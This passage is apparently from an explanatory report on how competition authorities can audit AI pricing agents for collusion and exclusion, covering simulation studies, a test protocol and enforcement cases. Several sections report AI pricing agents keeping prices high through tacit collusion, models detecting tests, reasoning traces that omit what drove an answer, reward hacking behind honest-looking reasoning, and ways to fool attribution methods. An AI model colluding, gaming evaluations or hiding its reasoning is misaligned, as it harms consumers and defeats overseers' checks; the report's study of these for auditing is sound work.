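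Keppo and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using a version of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that anyone can download. In each round, an agent received its unit cost of $1, its last plan, and its own results and its rivals' prices from up to 100 past rounds, but not the demand formula. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran each condition 10 times.

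In the control condition, the instructions gave future profits no weight, and two agents settled at the competitive price of $1.47. With instructions to value future profits, both agents settled at $1.80, not far below the monopoly price of $1.92. The control shows that the model could compete in this market, so the higher price was not just a mistake about demand.

The researchers then added more sellers:

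| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise above the two-seller competitive price | Rise above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| Three | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding competitors breaks up collusion, but they compared every group with the competitive price for two sellers. Under their demand formula, the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises, to about $1.31 for five. The last column corrects for this. Five agents never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds, yet even the cheapest charged about 15% above the competitive price. Having four or more sellers helped customers but did not restore competitive prices.

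Differences between two agents also lowered prices. Prices were 10% above the competitive price when only one agent valued future profits, and 7% above it when only one could see its rival's past prices. A language model paired with a Q-learning algorithm never reached a stable price, and the rise was 2% if the algorithm had stopped learning and 8% if it was still learning. A difference in model size had little effect on price. A large and a small version of the same model still charged 21% above the competitive price, though they took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195.

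It would be risky to drop a case against Alder and Birch because their agents come from different suppliers. When the researchers repeated some conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two agents that valued future profits charged 57% too much. The overcharge was still 36% when only one of them valued the future, and 42% when only one saw its rival's prices. Both mismatched pairs charged more than the matched pair of DeepSeek agents.

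### Testing whether a system drives rivals out

A simulated market can also include competitors that enter and leave. Parekh (2025), in *The Role of Information and Algorithms in Digital Markets*, reports such an experiment, run with Arina Nikandrova. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the decisions for an established firm and for each newcomer. The established firm chose how much to produce, and higher output meant a lower market price. When the firm had no rival, a potential newcomer appeared either every period or half the time, saw the firm's output and decided whether to enter. A newcomer that entered could later leave. The prompts included an instruction to maximize long-term profit and did not mention excluding anyone. Each setting had 10 runs of 300 periods.

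When the products were identical, a monopolist would earn most by producing 50 units, and a newcomer could no longer cover its costs if the established firm produced about 75.5. When newcomers appeared half the time, the established firm's output was within 10% of 75.5 units for 82% of the time it had a rival, and the share of newcomers that made any money fell from 39.5% in the first 100 periods to 7.3% in the last 100. When newcomers always appeared, its output was within that range 93% of the time it had a rival, and the share that made any money fell from 19.7% to 1.3%.

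This looks like learned exclusion, but the agent may just have been bad at finding the most profitable output. When it had the market to itself, it produced too much, and came within 10% of the most profitable output in only 16% of periods in the first case and 1% in the second. Its output without a rival was higher when newcomers always appeared, which fits deterrence. However, it also overproduced when the products differed and theory predicted that it would tolerate a rival. An auditor could separate the two explanations by adding a control market that no newcomer can enter. If the agent still produced 70 units there, deterrence could not be the reason.

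An authority would also have to compare the result with the legal test. The established firm in this experiment has a fixed cost of 300 and no cost per unit, so at 75.5 units its average total cost is about 4. If a newcomer stays and makes its best reply, the market price is about 12. The established firm still makes a profit at that price, which would pass the AKZO cost test even though the newcomer makes no profit.

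### Forcing a price cut

High prices in a simulation can arise because sellers punish price cuts or because they have failed to learn to compete. To tell which, Calvano and colleagues made one seller cut its price and watched how the other responded.

Their market had two sellers with similar but not identical products. Keppo and colleagues later borrowed it, so the competitive and monopoly prices are again about 1.47 and 1.92. Each seller used Q-learning with 15 possible prices and remembered only the last pair of prices. That gives 225 situations and 3,375 estimates of long-run profit. After every period, the algorithm updated one of them:

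new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how much weight new experience gets. The discount factor δ, 0.95, makes future profits count slightly less than present ones. If the old estimate is 6.00, the seller earns 0.30 and the best estimate in the new situation is 6.40, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.40), or about 6.06. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and a session ended when neither algorithm's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

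The researchers measured the profit gain, which is 0% if the sellers earn competitive profits and 100% if they earn monopoly profits. It was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. If each seller would earn £100 under competition and £150 under monopoly, a gain in that range means each earns £135 to £145.

They then took each trained pair and forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price in response, and both then climbed back to their old prices, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller forced to cut its price ended up worse off, typically losing 3% to 4% of its discounted profits.

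Small cuts are especially useful to an auditor. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the second seller dropped to about 1.54 however small the first seller's cut was. After a small cut, both sellers went below the forced price before they recovered. Neither needed to go that low just to keep its customers. In April, Alder's agent only matched Birch's £225, which fits either explanation.

The experiment also included controls. In one, the algorithms had no memory, so they could not punish rivals, and they made only modest profit gains. In another, the researchers gave future profits much less weight, and the profit gain fell to 16%. Up to about 12 percentage points of that could have come from the limited choice of prices, so a control may show some profit gain even when the algorithms compete.

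An authority would have reasonable evidence of a punishment strategy if the responding price cut was deeper than the original, prices then recovered, the seller that cut first lost money overall, and none of this happened in the control. It would still have to prove an agreement under Article 101 or section 1.

### How much depends on design and training time

Calvano and colleagues found substantial profit gains with three sellers (64%) and four (56%). Later researchers have found that other choices matter more. Parekh summarises work by John Asker and colleagues in which Q-learning led to collusive prices when the algorithm learned only from the prices it had charged, but not when it also calculated what other prices would have earned.

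Bichler and colleagues tested seven other learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings, including each algorithm against itself, and ran them for 10 million periods. One, UCB, kept prices near the maximum when paired with itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. The sellers offered identical products, but that does not seem to explain the low prices, because Q-learning still achieved a profit gain above 77% when Calvano and colleagues tried identical products. The choice of algorithm seems to affect prices at least as much as the market does.

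Training can also take a long time. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, a session with mid-range settings lasted about 850,000 periods, or 97 years for a shop that changes its price once an hour. But profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm can train its algorithm in a simulation before using it. In Bichler and colleagues' market, pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own results took a median of about 600,000 periods to settle near the competitive price, so an auditor who stopped after 50,000 could mistake unfinished learning for collusion.

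An authority should test a learning algorithm in the state it had reached at the time of the conduct. For Q-learning, this requires a saved copy of the Q-table from the relevant week, because restarting the same code from scratch could produce a different strategy.

### Stress-testing the prompt

The CMA advises stress-testing prompts because a traditional algorithmic audit might not be enough, but it doesn't give a procedure. One can change the wording of the instruction, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prices change. This is worth testing because Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that seemingly innocuous phrases can substantially alter how far prices exceed the competitive level.

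An auditor of Alder might write 20 versions of "maximise profit over the year" that a manager would consider equivalent, and run each one in the simulated market. If prices reached £240 under all 20, the wording would not be the cause. If they reached £240 only under Alder's own wording, the auditor would then ask whether anyone at Alder had tried any other wording, which would bear on negligence.

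The auditor should also add an explicit instruction not to collude. In Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini experiment, this instruction moved two agents' prices from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to cost. The effect is large, but it comes from only five runs per condition. GPT-5-mini agents that ignored the future also priced 29% below the competitive level without the instruction, so this model may tend to overreact to its prompt. An authority that finds the instruction in Alder's files still has to check that it was in the live system in June.

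### Changing live conduct

A live A/B test does not require simulated customers. The authority has to specify the change, how many randomly chosen users will see it and how long the test will last. It also needs either the firm's consent or the legal power to order the test.

Experiments work best when the system treats each user separately. A marketplace could rank products for 5% of visitors without favouring its own brand, and the authority could compare their purchases and returns with those of other visitors. If the test group bought more from other sellers and returned fewer products, that would suggest the normal ranking was steering people towards worse choices.

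Prices are harder to test. Suppose Alder charges £20 less to a random 5% of its customers. Birch's agent may not see the lower price. If it does not, it cannot react, and the test measures only how customers respond to a £20 discount. That would help to build the simulated market or calculate regret, but it would not show whether Birch's agent retaliates against price cuts. To provoke a response, Alder would have to lower the public price for everyone, perhaps on 20 randomly chosen products out of 40.

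A small test may not measure demand properly. A random 5% of customers normally buys about 150 coffee machines a month, and that number would vary by roughly 12 by chance. If the discount raised sales by 10%, the extra 15 machines would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. The £3,000 experiment would probably have to be several times larger.

### A protocol for the two retailers

The CMA could combine these designs to test the agents that set the June prices. It would first take frozen copies of both agents and write down the rule for interpreting the results. It could then safely show the firms the rule, because they could no longer adjust the copies to pass the test.

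1. **Check the copies.** Replay a sample of June's recorded inputs. Continue only if each agent's average price is within £3 of what it really charged.
2. **Build the market.** Estimate demand from both shops' sales records, with a low, a middle and a high estimate of how readily customers switch.
3. **Run 90 simulations.** Each starts at £200 and lasts for 1,000 hourly decisions, about six weeks. Divide them equally between three conditions, and use each demand estimate for 10 runs in every condition.
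   - *Untouched:* the agents follow their real instructions.
   - *Forced cut:* after 700 decisions, Birch's price drops by £20 for a day.
   - *Control:* the same cut, but both agents have instructions to consider only that day's profit.
4. **Apply the rule.** A run shows punishment if Alder's agent goes below Birch's forced price, both prices later return to within £5 of their old level, and Birch earns less than it did on average in the untouched runs with the same demand estimate. The CMA treats the test as positive if this happens in at least 24 of the 30 forced-cut runs and at most 6 of the control runs, and if untouched prices average at least £15 more than control prices before the cut. It treats the test as negative if at most 6 forced-cut runs show punishment, and as inconclusive otherwise.

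The numbers are a matter of judgement, but fixing them beforehand stops either side from later choosing a measure that favours it. If the pattern appeared by luck in half of all runs, fewer than one in a thousand sets of 30 runs would show it 24 or more times.

The time needed looks manageable. A run of 1,000 rounds took Keppo and colleagues roughly 48 to 72 hours. At that speed, 90 runs would take six to nine days if 30 ran at once.

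### When the test differs from the market

A simulation that leaves out the real rival can give the wrong answer. When Calvano and colleagues separated their trained algorithms and gave each a new partner, the average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then rose again in less than a tenth of the original training time. An auditor who tested Alder's agent briefly against a stand-in might clear a system that was colluding with Birch's. The CMA should test the two real agents together, and include any other shop that sells a significant number of coffee machines. It can check the simulated market against a known event. If Birch's real prices dipped for two days in June, for example, the copies should respond to a similar dip roughly as the live agents did.

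Alder's deleted model is a harder problem. The June test uses the version that arrived in May, so it provides little evidence about April. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. In its model, two sellers use the same language model, and retraining changes that language model's preference for high prices. If the supplier still had the versions from before and after the missing one, and both punished price cuts, the CMA might reasonably suspect that the missing one did too. That would be much weaker evidence than a test of a frozen copy of the missing version.

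Random variation is easier to deal with. In one setting that Parekh and Nikandrova tried, where newcomers did not leave at random, the established firm ended up driving rivals out in seven of the 10 runs and tolerating them in the other three. A single run could have supported either side in court. The authority should report every run, including those that failed, and give both firms the means to repeat them.

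A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. Recent models sometimes show signs of detecting evaluations, according to OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. A round-numbered wholesale price and a rival called "Seller 2" are clues that a pricing agent is being tested. Investigators can remove most such clues by sending test data through the normal connection in the usual format, with real product names and realistic figures. They can also compare the agent's test prices with its live prices in similar conditions. If Alder's agent undercuts Birch's in every simulation but never did so in six months of trading, the CMA should give more weight to the trading record.

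## Reading code, logs and the AI's own explanations

An experiment can show that Alder's agent follows Birch's price, but not whether anyone at Alder wanted it to. To find that out, investigators have to read the firm's internal records, including its source code, settings, instructions and logs. Language-model agents also write explanations of their own decisions. These explanations can be wrong even when they are clear, and investigators may be tempted to rely on them because anyone can understand them.

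### Code, training data and reward settings

Source code contains a system's explicit rules, so an auditor can learn from it what data the system receives, what limits apply to its prices and what goal it was given. Sometimes that is enough. If the code collects a competitor's unpublished prices from a shared database, the authority has found an exchange of confidential information. In the CMA's case about posters, as Goodwin describes it, two sellers each used software that undercut every rival except the other, and somebody must have chosen that exception.

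Code is much less informative when the system has learned its own strategy. The Q-learning update rule fits on one line, and the same line can lead to high or low prices depending on the data the algorithm learns from. The code around a language-model agent may do little more than send market data to the model and read back a price.

An auditor can see what the developers encouraged by checking the settings for the reward, which is the score a learning system is trained to increase. The auditor would expect a retailer's pricing algorithm to be rewarded for the retailer's own profit. If the reward also rose with a competitor's profit, the retailer would struggle to find an innocent explanation. A heavy weight on future profit is harder to interpret, because any patient business might want it, but it also makes avoiding a price war worthwhile.

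These settings can be especially useful in self-preferencing cases. Suppose a dominant marketplace ranks kettles by the chance of a sale multiplied by what the marketplace earns from it. Its own kettle has a 4% chance of selling and earns it £9, for a score of 36p. Another seller's kettle has a 6% chance and earns it £4 in commission, for a score of 24p. The marketplace's kettle ranks first even though customers are less likely to buy it. An auditor who reads the formula can see that it favours the marketplace's products, even though the code contains no explicit instruction to do so.

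Training data can help in a similar way. If a firm trained its algorithm on prices from a period when a cartel was operating, the algorithm may have learned to keep charging cartel prices. But the training data for a general-purpose language model are enormous, and the supplier holds them. Fish and colleagues note that tracing a feature of a model's output to particular training documents is an unsolved problem, so they could not say what had taught their pricing agents to avoid price wars. They suggest that public writing about antitrust, including academic papers and court cases, may have contributed, in which case prosecuting algorithmic collusion might make it slightly more common by adding to that writing.

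### Decision logs and human overrides

A good decision log records every price, when the system set it, what inputs it used, which version was running and whether a person changed the result. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, argued in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that automation gives investigators more evidence. He said that every query to a pricing assistant leaves a log and every change of settings has a timestamp. He also expects more people to know about an algorithmic arrangement than about a traditional cartel, including engineers, data scientists and the account managers who sold the software.

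This seems right for shared pricing tools, but only if somebody keeps the logs. Even complete logs from Alder might contain only public prices, costs and sales figures. Investigators would then know exactly what the agent did but still have no evidence of an understanding with Birch.

Human overrides are often more revealing than the system's own decisions. Suppose Alder's log for June had contained these entries:

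| Time | Birch's price | Agent's proposed price | Price charged | Changed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June, 09:00 | £240 | £240 | £240 | Nobody |
| 5 June, 14:00 | £240 | £229 | £240 | Pricing manager |
| 9 June, 11:00 | £240 | £231 | £240 | Pricing manager |

The agent twice tried to undercut Birch, and a person stopped it. The authority could then interview that person about the decision, which is a fairly ordinary investigation. Auditors could also look for a pattern over a longer period. If managers accepted 95% of the agent's proposed price increases but only 30% of its proposed cuts, they could keep prices high even though the agent was competing.

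Prompts can restore evidence of intent in the same way, particularly if the firm keeps old drafts. A manager might try two instructions, notice that the agent stops undercutting Birch under one of them, and choose that one for this reason. Glad thinks intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, whoever or whatever wrote the pricing rule. On that view, the manager's choice would be good evidence of intent, but a US authority would still need to prove an agreement with Birch.

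Investigators should also look at messages sent around the time of a malfunction, because people who rarely discuss an automated system may discuss it frankly when it breaks. Goodwin quotes emails in which the poster sellers complained to each other when the software failed to follow their deal. One seller had removed the other from an "ignore list" after presuming that the other's software was broken.

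### When nobody has looked

In most early investigations, when a firm says that nobody can explain its pricing system, at least part of what it calls unexplainable will probably be something nobody has looked into. Nobody has counted how often this happens. Someone can always explain a fixed repricing rule. The supplier of a shared tool normally knows what data goes into it, even if clients never asked. With a learning algorithm or a language-model agent, somebody chose the goal, the data feed and the limits on prices, and can say what they were.

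An authority may still not know why the agent, given that goal and that data, chose £240 rather than £229, but it might not need to. If the agent was using a competitor's confidential data, or a manager was blocking its price cuts, the case would not depend on the agent's reasons. Those reasons would matter much more if Alder and Birch had given two separate agents only public data and not intervened.

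So an authority should ask early what the firm did to understand its system. Glad also says that blaming the model leads to further questions. Goodwin advises firms to keep records of an algorithm's inputs, business logic and outputs, and of the decisions behind its design. The CMA has told businesses that they may need to audit the input data and statistical methods behind their prices, including those of an outside supplier. If Alder did none of this, its managers are partly responsible for their own ignorance, which would matter in deciding whether Alder was negligent.

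### Estimating which inputs moved a price

Feature-attribution methods divide the credit for a decision among the inputs that led to it. Many use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the gains from cooperation.

Suppose a pricing agent charged £240 for a coffee machine on a day when its rival also charged £240 and sales were strong. On an ordinary day, with the rival at £200 and normal sales, it charged £200. The auditor wants to know how much of the £40 difference came from each input, and runs the agent on all four combinations:

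| Rival's price | Sales | Agent's price |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | Normal | £200 |
| £240 | Normal | £210 |
| £200 | Strong | £205 |
| £240 | Strong | £240 |

Changing the rival's price adds £10 if the auditor does it before changing sales, and £35 if the auditor does it afterwards. The average, £22.50, is the share attributed to the rival's price. Strong sales add £5 or £30, depending on the order, so their share is £17.50. The two shares add up to £40. With 20 inputs there would be more than a million combinations, so software normally estimates the shares from a sample of them.

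The arithmetic is correct, but the two shares can easily mislead. On its own, the rival's higher price would have raised the agent's price by £10, not the £22.50 that someone who read only the shares might think. Most of the increase, £25, required both a high rival price and strong sales at the same time.

The answer also depends on what the auditor compares the decision with. Suppose the retailer's expert compared it with the previous day, when sales were normal but the rival was already charging £240. The agent's price would have risen from £210 to £240, and the expert could truthfully attribute the whole £30 rise to strong sales, because the rival's price had not changed. An authority should therefore ask for results from several comparisons, or choose the comparison itself.

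A dishonest firm could go further and design its system to fool attribution methods. These methods often test combinations of inputs that never occur in reality, such as heavy demand in a market where every rival has slashed its price. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built a racially biased classifier that detected such artificial inputs and gave unbiased outputs for them. Two popular attribution methods then produced harmless-looking explanations, even though the classifier still discriminated in real cases.

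Even an honest and accurate attribution does not reveal a motive. An agent might follow its rival's price to £22.50 because that price contains information about demand, because the agent wants to keep its customers, or because it is punishing a price cut. Attribution is better suited to rankings, where a large effect from the seller's identity would be suspicious in itself.

### Looking inside the model

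Interpretability researchers try to explain a model by examining its internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer became Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than attribution to inputs, because the researchers identified an intermediate step and showed that changing it changed the result.

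The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. Internally, it estimated the size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately, then combined the two. But when they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. If a model can misdescribe how it adds two numbers, an investigator should be wary of its account of a pricing strategy. The researchers' own method, however, gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

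Another Anthropic study from 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, was more like an audit. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find it. Competition authorities will usually be closer to the fourth team's position unless the supplier cooperates or they can compel access.

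Neither study examined a competitive decision. Fish and colleagues studied their agents' written plans and behaviour to explain how the agents set prices. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they still describe the intentions of language models as largely uninterpretable, even to the models' developers.

An authority might try something like the Dallas experiment on a pricing agent. Researchers would look for internal activity associated with retaliation when the agent considers undercutting, suppress it, and see whether the agent then cuts its price. If it did, that could establish that the agent had kept its price up because it expected retaliation. The test is plausible, but it would need the weights and a specialist team, and the authority would have to persuade a court to rely on a method with little history in competition cases. It would also not resolve the legal problem, since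 a seller may lawfully anticipate its competitor's reaction.

### What pricing agents wrote in their plans

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 in the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, but not the formula for demand. The agents could communicate only through their prices and were not told that their competitor was also an AI. Because the model had no memory between periods, each agent wrote down its plans and insights and received them in the next period.

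The researchers compared two prompts. In both, they told the agent to explore different strategies and make long-run profit its top priority. In one, which can be called the profit prompt, they added that the agent should not do anything that undermined profitability. In the other, the undercutting prompt, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and noted that pricing below the competitor usually means selling more. They did not mention retaliation or suggest cooperating with the other seller in either prompt.

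Over the last 50 periods, agents with the undercutting prompt charged 1.69 on average, about 15% above the competitive price and roughly halfway from there to the monopoly price. Agents with the profit prompt charged considerably more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits were close to the monopoly level. Each prompt had 21 runs, and the difference in prices was far too large to be chance. Agents with the profit prompt also said, when asked, that a lower price would sell more, so extra information in the undercutting prompt does not alone explain the difference.

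An investigator would probably find either prompt unremarkable, so a clean prompt should not clear a firm. Some instructions that sound like safeguards should not clear a firm either. The researchers rewrote part of the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit was better than later profit, which should make collusion less attractive. Over 12 runs, the average price was still 1.69. High prices also persisted when they repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

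To find out why prices were so high, the researchers split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and about 60% of those came from agents with the profit prompt. The researchers used software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. By this measure, 221 of the 239 were closer in meaning to a wish to avoid a price war than to a wish to start one.

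That is only a correlation, and the agents might have written about price wars without acting on what they wrote. One group of sentences in the plans was about reducing production costs, which the agents could not do. So the researchers used a method they call implantation. They returned to an early point in a run, replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence, erased its insights and let it choose a price. They then compared this price with the agent's original choice.

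| Implanted sentence | Average change in price | Change with the profit prompt | Change with the undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Prices moved in the direction of the implanted sentence, and they moved further when the sentence went against what the original prompt had encouraged. Erasing the insights may also have affected prices, but that would not explain why they rose in one experiment and fell in the other. The changes were fairly small, though. With the undercutting prompt, agents charged about 0.22 more than the competitive price, and a sentence about price wars typically moved the price by much less. Fear of a price war was one cause of the high prices, and the plans do not fully explain the rest.

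I think this is the most useful method here for an authority, provided the firm has saved the agent's notes.

The CMA could remove a line about Birch retaliating from the notes that Alder's agent had on 14 June, then replay the decision. If the agent chose a lower price without the line, the line had affected its decision. A keyword search would be a poor substitute because few of the sentences in this experiment mentioned a price war.

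### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Many newer models write a long reasoning trace before every answer. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, describes using a second language model as a monitor to read o3-mini's reasoning on coding tasks. This could catch far more cheating than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model. An authority could use the same approach to search millions of pricing decisions for signs that an agent expected retaliation.

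But finding nothing would not clear the agent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring reasoning traces but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and may become less reliable as developers change how they build models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. A pricing agent might likewise rely on Birch's price but mention only demand in its reasoning.

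An AI's written reasoning can become misleading even if nobody intends it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which a model was trained with a routine penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. With that penalty, the model learned to cheat on its tasks while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve them.

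Future models may also do less of their reasoning in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, this could make reasoning traces less faithful to how the model reaches its answers, although nobody had reported seeing the problem in Astra.

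### Penalising the words instead of the conduct

A firm worried about its agent's traces might train the agent not to write about collusion. An accident at Google suggests that this could make matters worse. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

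*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In a training run where a penalty could reach the reasoning, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent there, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. An auditor who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

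The result comes from one small run unrelated to pricing, so the percentages may not carry over. *CoT Monitoring* also found that light training against a monitor of the model's reasoning could improve its behaviour, but a retailer could not easily tell when that training had gone too far. If Alder's supplier penalised every mention of retaliation, the agent might keep charging £240 and write only about strong demand. That would deprive Alder of its best warning and the CMA of evidence.

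Firms face a similar choice with software that checks employees' emails for signs of anticompetitive conduct. Goodwin distinguishes tools that alert the compliance team from tools that reword a message before it is sent, and warns that using them to hide unlawful conduct could itself suggest wrongdoing. A firm should treat a worrying trace as an alert, leave the text unchanged and change how the agent sets prices. An instruction not to collude differs from a penalty for mentioning collusion because it addresses the conduct. An authority that finds such a penalty should ask who requested it and why. Google's accident shows that a firm can penalise reasoning without trying to conceal anything.

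### Questioning the AI

If investigators asked Alder's agent why it charged £240, a new session would have no memory of 14 June, whereas an employee would draw on memory and could face penalties for lying. If the CMA gave the agent the log, it could generate a plausible reason, but so could anyone else who read the log. Asking 100 times might produce 60 answers about demand and 40 about Birch, but that would not mean demand was 60% of the reason.

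Asking the AI general questions is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. Yet agents built on GPT-4 had already charged far more than the competitive price in their experiments. The answer might still be legally correct, since those agents never made an agreement. A retailer that relied on such an answer could argue that it acted in good faith, but it would have done very little to check.

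Like an expert writing a report, the agent interprets events it did not witness. But an expert has to set out a method that the other side's expert can check, and can answer questions about it in court, while the agent gives an answer without a method. Investigators can still test that answer. If the agent attributes the price to low stock, they can replay the decision with plenty of stock. If it charges £240 again, the explanation was wrong. If it charges £215, stock mattered, and the authority can rely on the replay without trusting the agent's answer.

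A court or tribunal might consider an AI agent's after-the-fact explanation. EU courts judge evidence mainly by its reliability, and the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal has wide discretion over what to admit. A proposed US rule, published for comment in August 2025, would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The agent's explanation would probably do badly under any of these approaches unless a test supported it.

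Notes that the agent wrote at the time deserve more weight than explanations it gave later. Alder's agent read its notes before choosing the next price, so they could have influenced what it charged. Investigators can test this by changing the notes and seeing whether the agent sets a different price. The explanation that the agent first produced for the CMA in September had no influence on the price in June.

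## Investigations of pricing software

In the pricing-software cases that competition authorities have won or settled so far, software set or monitored the prices, but the most important evidence was of what people did. They made deals, threatened discounters or handed over confidential data, and often wrote about it.

### The poster sellers

Trod and GB eye both sold licensed sport and entertainment posters on Amazon's UK site. GB eye was also a wholesaler that supplied Trod. According to Travers Smith's *Price-fixing*, Trod complained that GB eye was undercutting it, and argued that a wholesaler had no interest in undermining its own key customers. The two companies agreed not to undercut each other unless a third seller was cheaper. The CMA found that the deal ran from March 2011 at the latest until at least July 2015. According to the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames*, each company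 set up its own repricing software to carry out the deal.

The case began when GB eye applied for leniency. It confessed and supplied evidence of the agreement, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Online retailers should tread carefully after Trod*. The CMA opened its investigation in December 2015 and issued its decision in August 2016. Such cases typically took well over a year. Trod admitted the agreement and the CMA fined it £163,371, while GB eye received immunity.

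The CMA needed to know little about the software beyond the fact that a seller could set it to ignore one competitor, and anyone can read a setting like that. The case would have been much harder to prove from prices alone, because two sellers using lawful price-matching programs could also end up not undercutting each other. The deal lasted more than four years before one of its members reported it.

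People also enforced prices in a group of European cases about electronics. Manufacturers including Philips and Pioneer used software to track retailers' online prices. As Goodwin describes, when a shop sold below the recommended price, the manufacturer allegedly threatened or punished it until it charged more. The European Commission imposed fines of more than €110 million, and the Dutch authority fined Samsung €40 million. This conduct is called resale price maintenance, and an authority can prove it from the threats without studying the monitoring software. But because many retailers used software that automatically matched competitors' prices, pressure on one discounter could also raise prices at shops the manufacturer had never contacted.

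### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024 and added landlords as defendants in January 2025.

According to the Department's complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage confidential details of their leases, including the rents tenants had agreed to pay, and RealPage used the data to train its models and calculate recommendations. Suppose a landlord in Raleigh has an empty flat and plans to ask $1,600 a month. A landlord across the street has just let similar flats for $1,700 and has told only RealPage. The software can use that figure to recommend $1,680 with little risk that the flat will stay empty. Without the data, the first landlord might have stayed at $1,600, and the second might have had to lower its rents to compete.

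The US Department of Justice had two legal theories. It alleged under section 1 of the Sherman Act that landlords had agreed with RealPage and with one another to share information and align their prices. It alleged under section 2 that RealPage had monopolised, or tried to monopolise, the market for this kind of software by preventing suppliers with less harmful products from competing effectively. A supplier that refused to pool landlords' confidential data would have had less to offer them.

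Much of the evidence in the complaint came from what people had said or written. A RealPage executive told one landlord that competitors' data might turn a $10 increase for the day into a $50 one. Another executive said "there is greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing with one another. A landlord liked the product because it used other subscribers' proprietary data, and described this as "classic price fixing". The government also objected to meetings where competing landlords discussed the software and their pricing.

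RealPage is the best-known case about pricing software, but no court has tested this evidence in a trial against the company. In the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (November 2025), both sides agreed to settle without testimony, a trial or any admission, so the case did not end in a finding that anyone had broken the law.

### What RealPage agreed to change

According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement aims to stop the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents and to end practices that align competing landlords' prices. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists most of the detailed terms. The second column of this table gives possible ways to check each term.

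| Term | What a monitor could examine |
|---|---|
| With limited exceptions, the software may not use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent | The data feeds into the live software |
| RealPage may train models on non-public data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases | The dates and lease status in the training data |
| Models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state | The location variables in each model |
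| RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices | The settings, and test recommendations when demand falls |
| RealPage may not survey the market for sensitive data or discuss non-public data at meetings about the software | Emails, agendas and interviews with people who attended |

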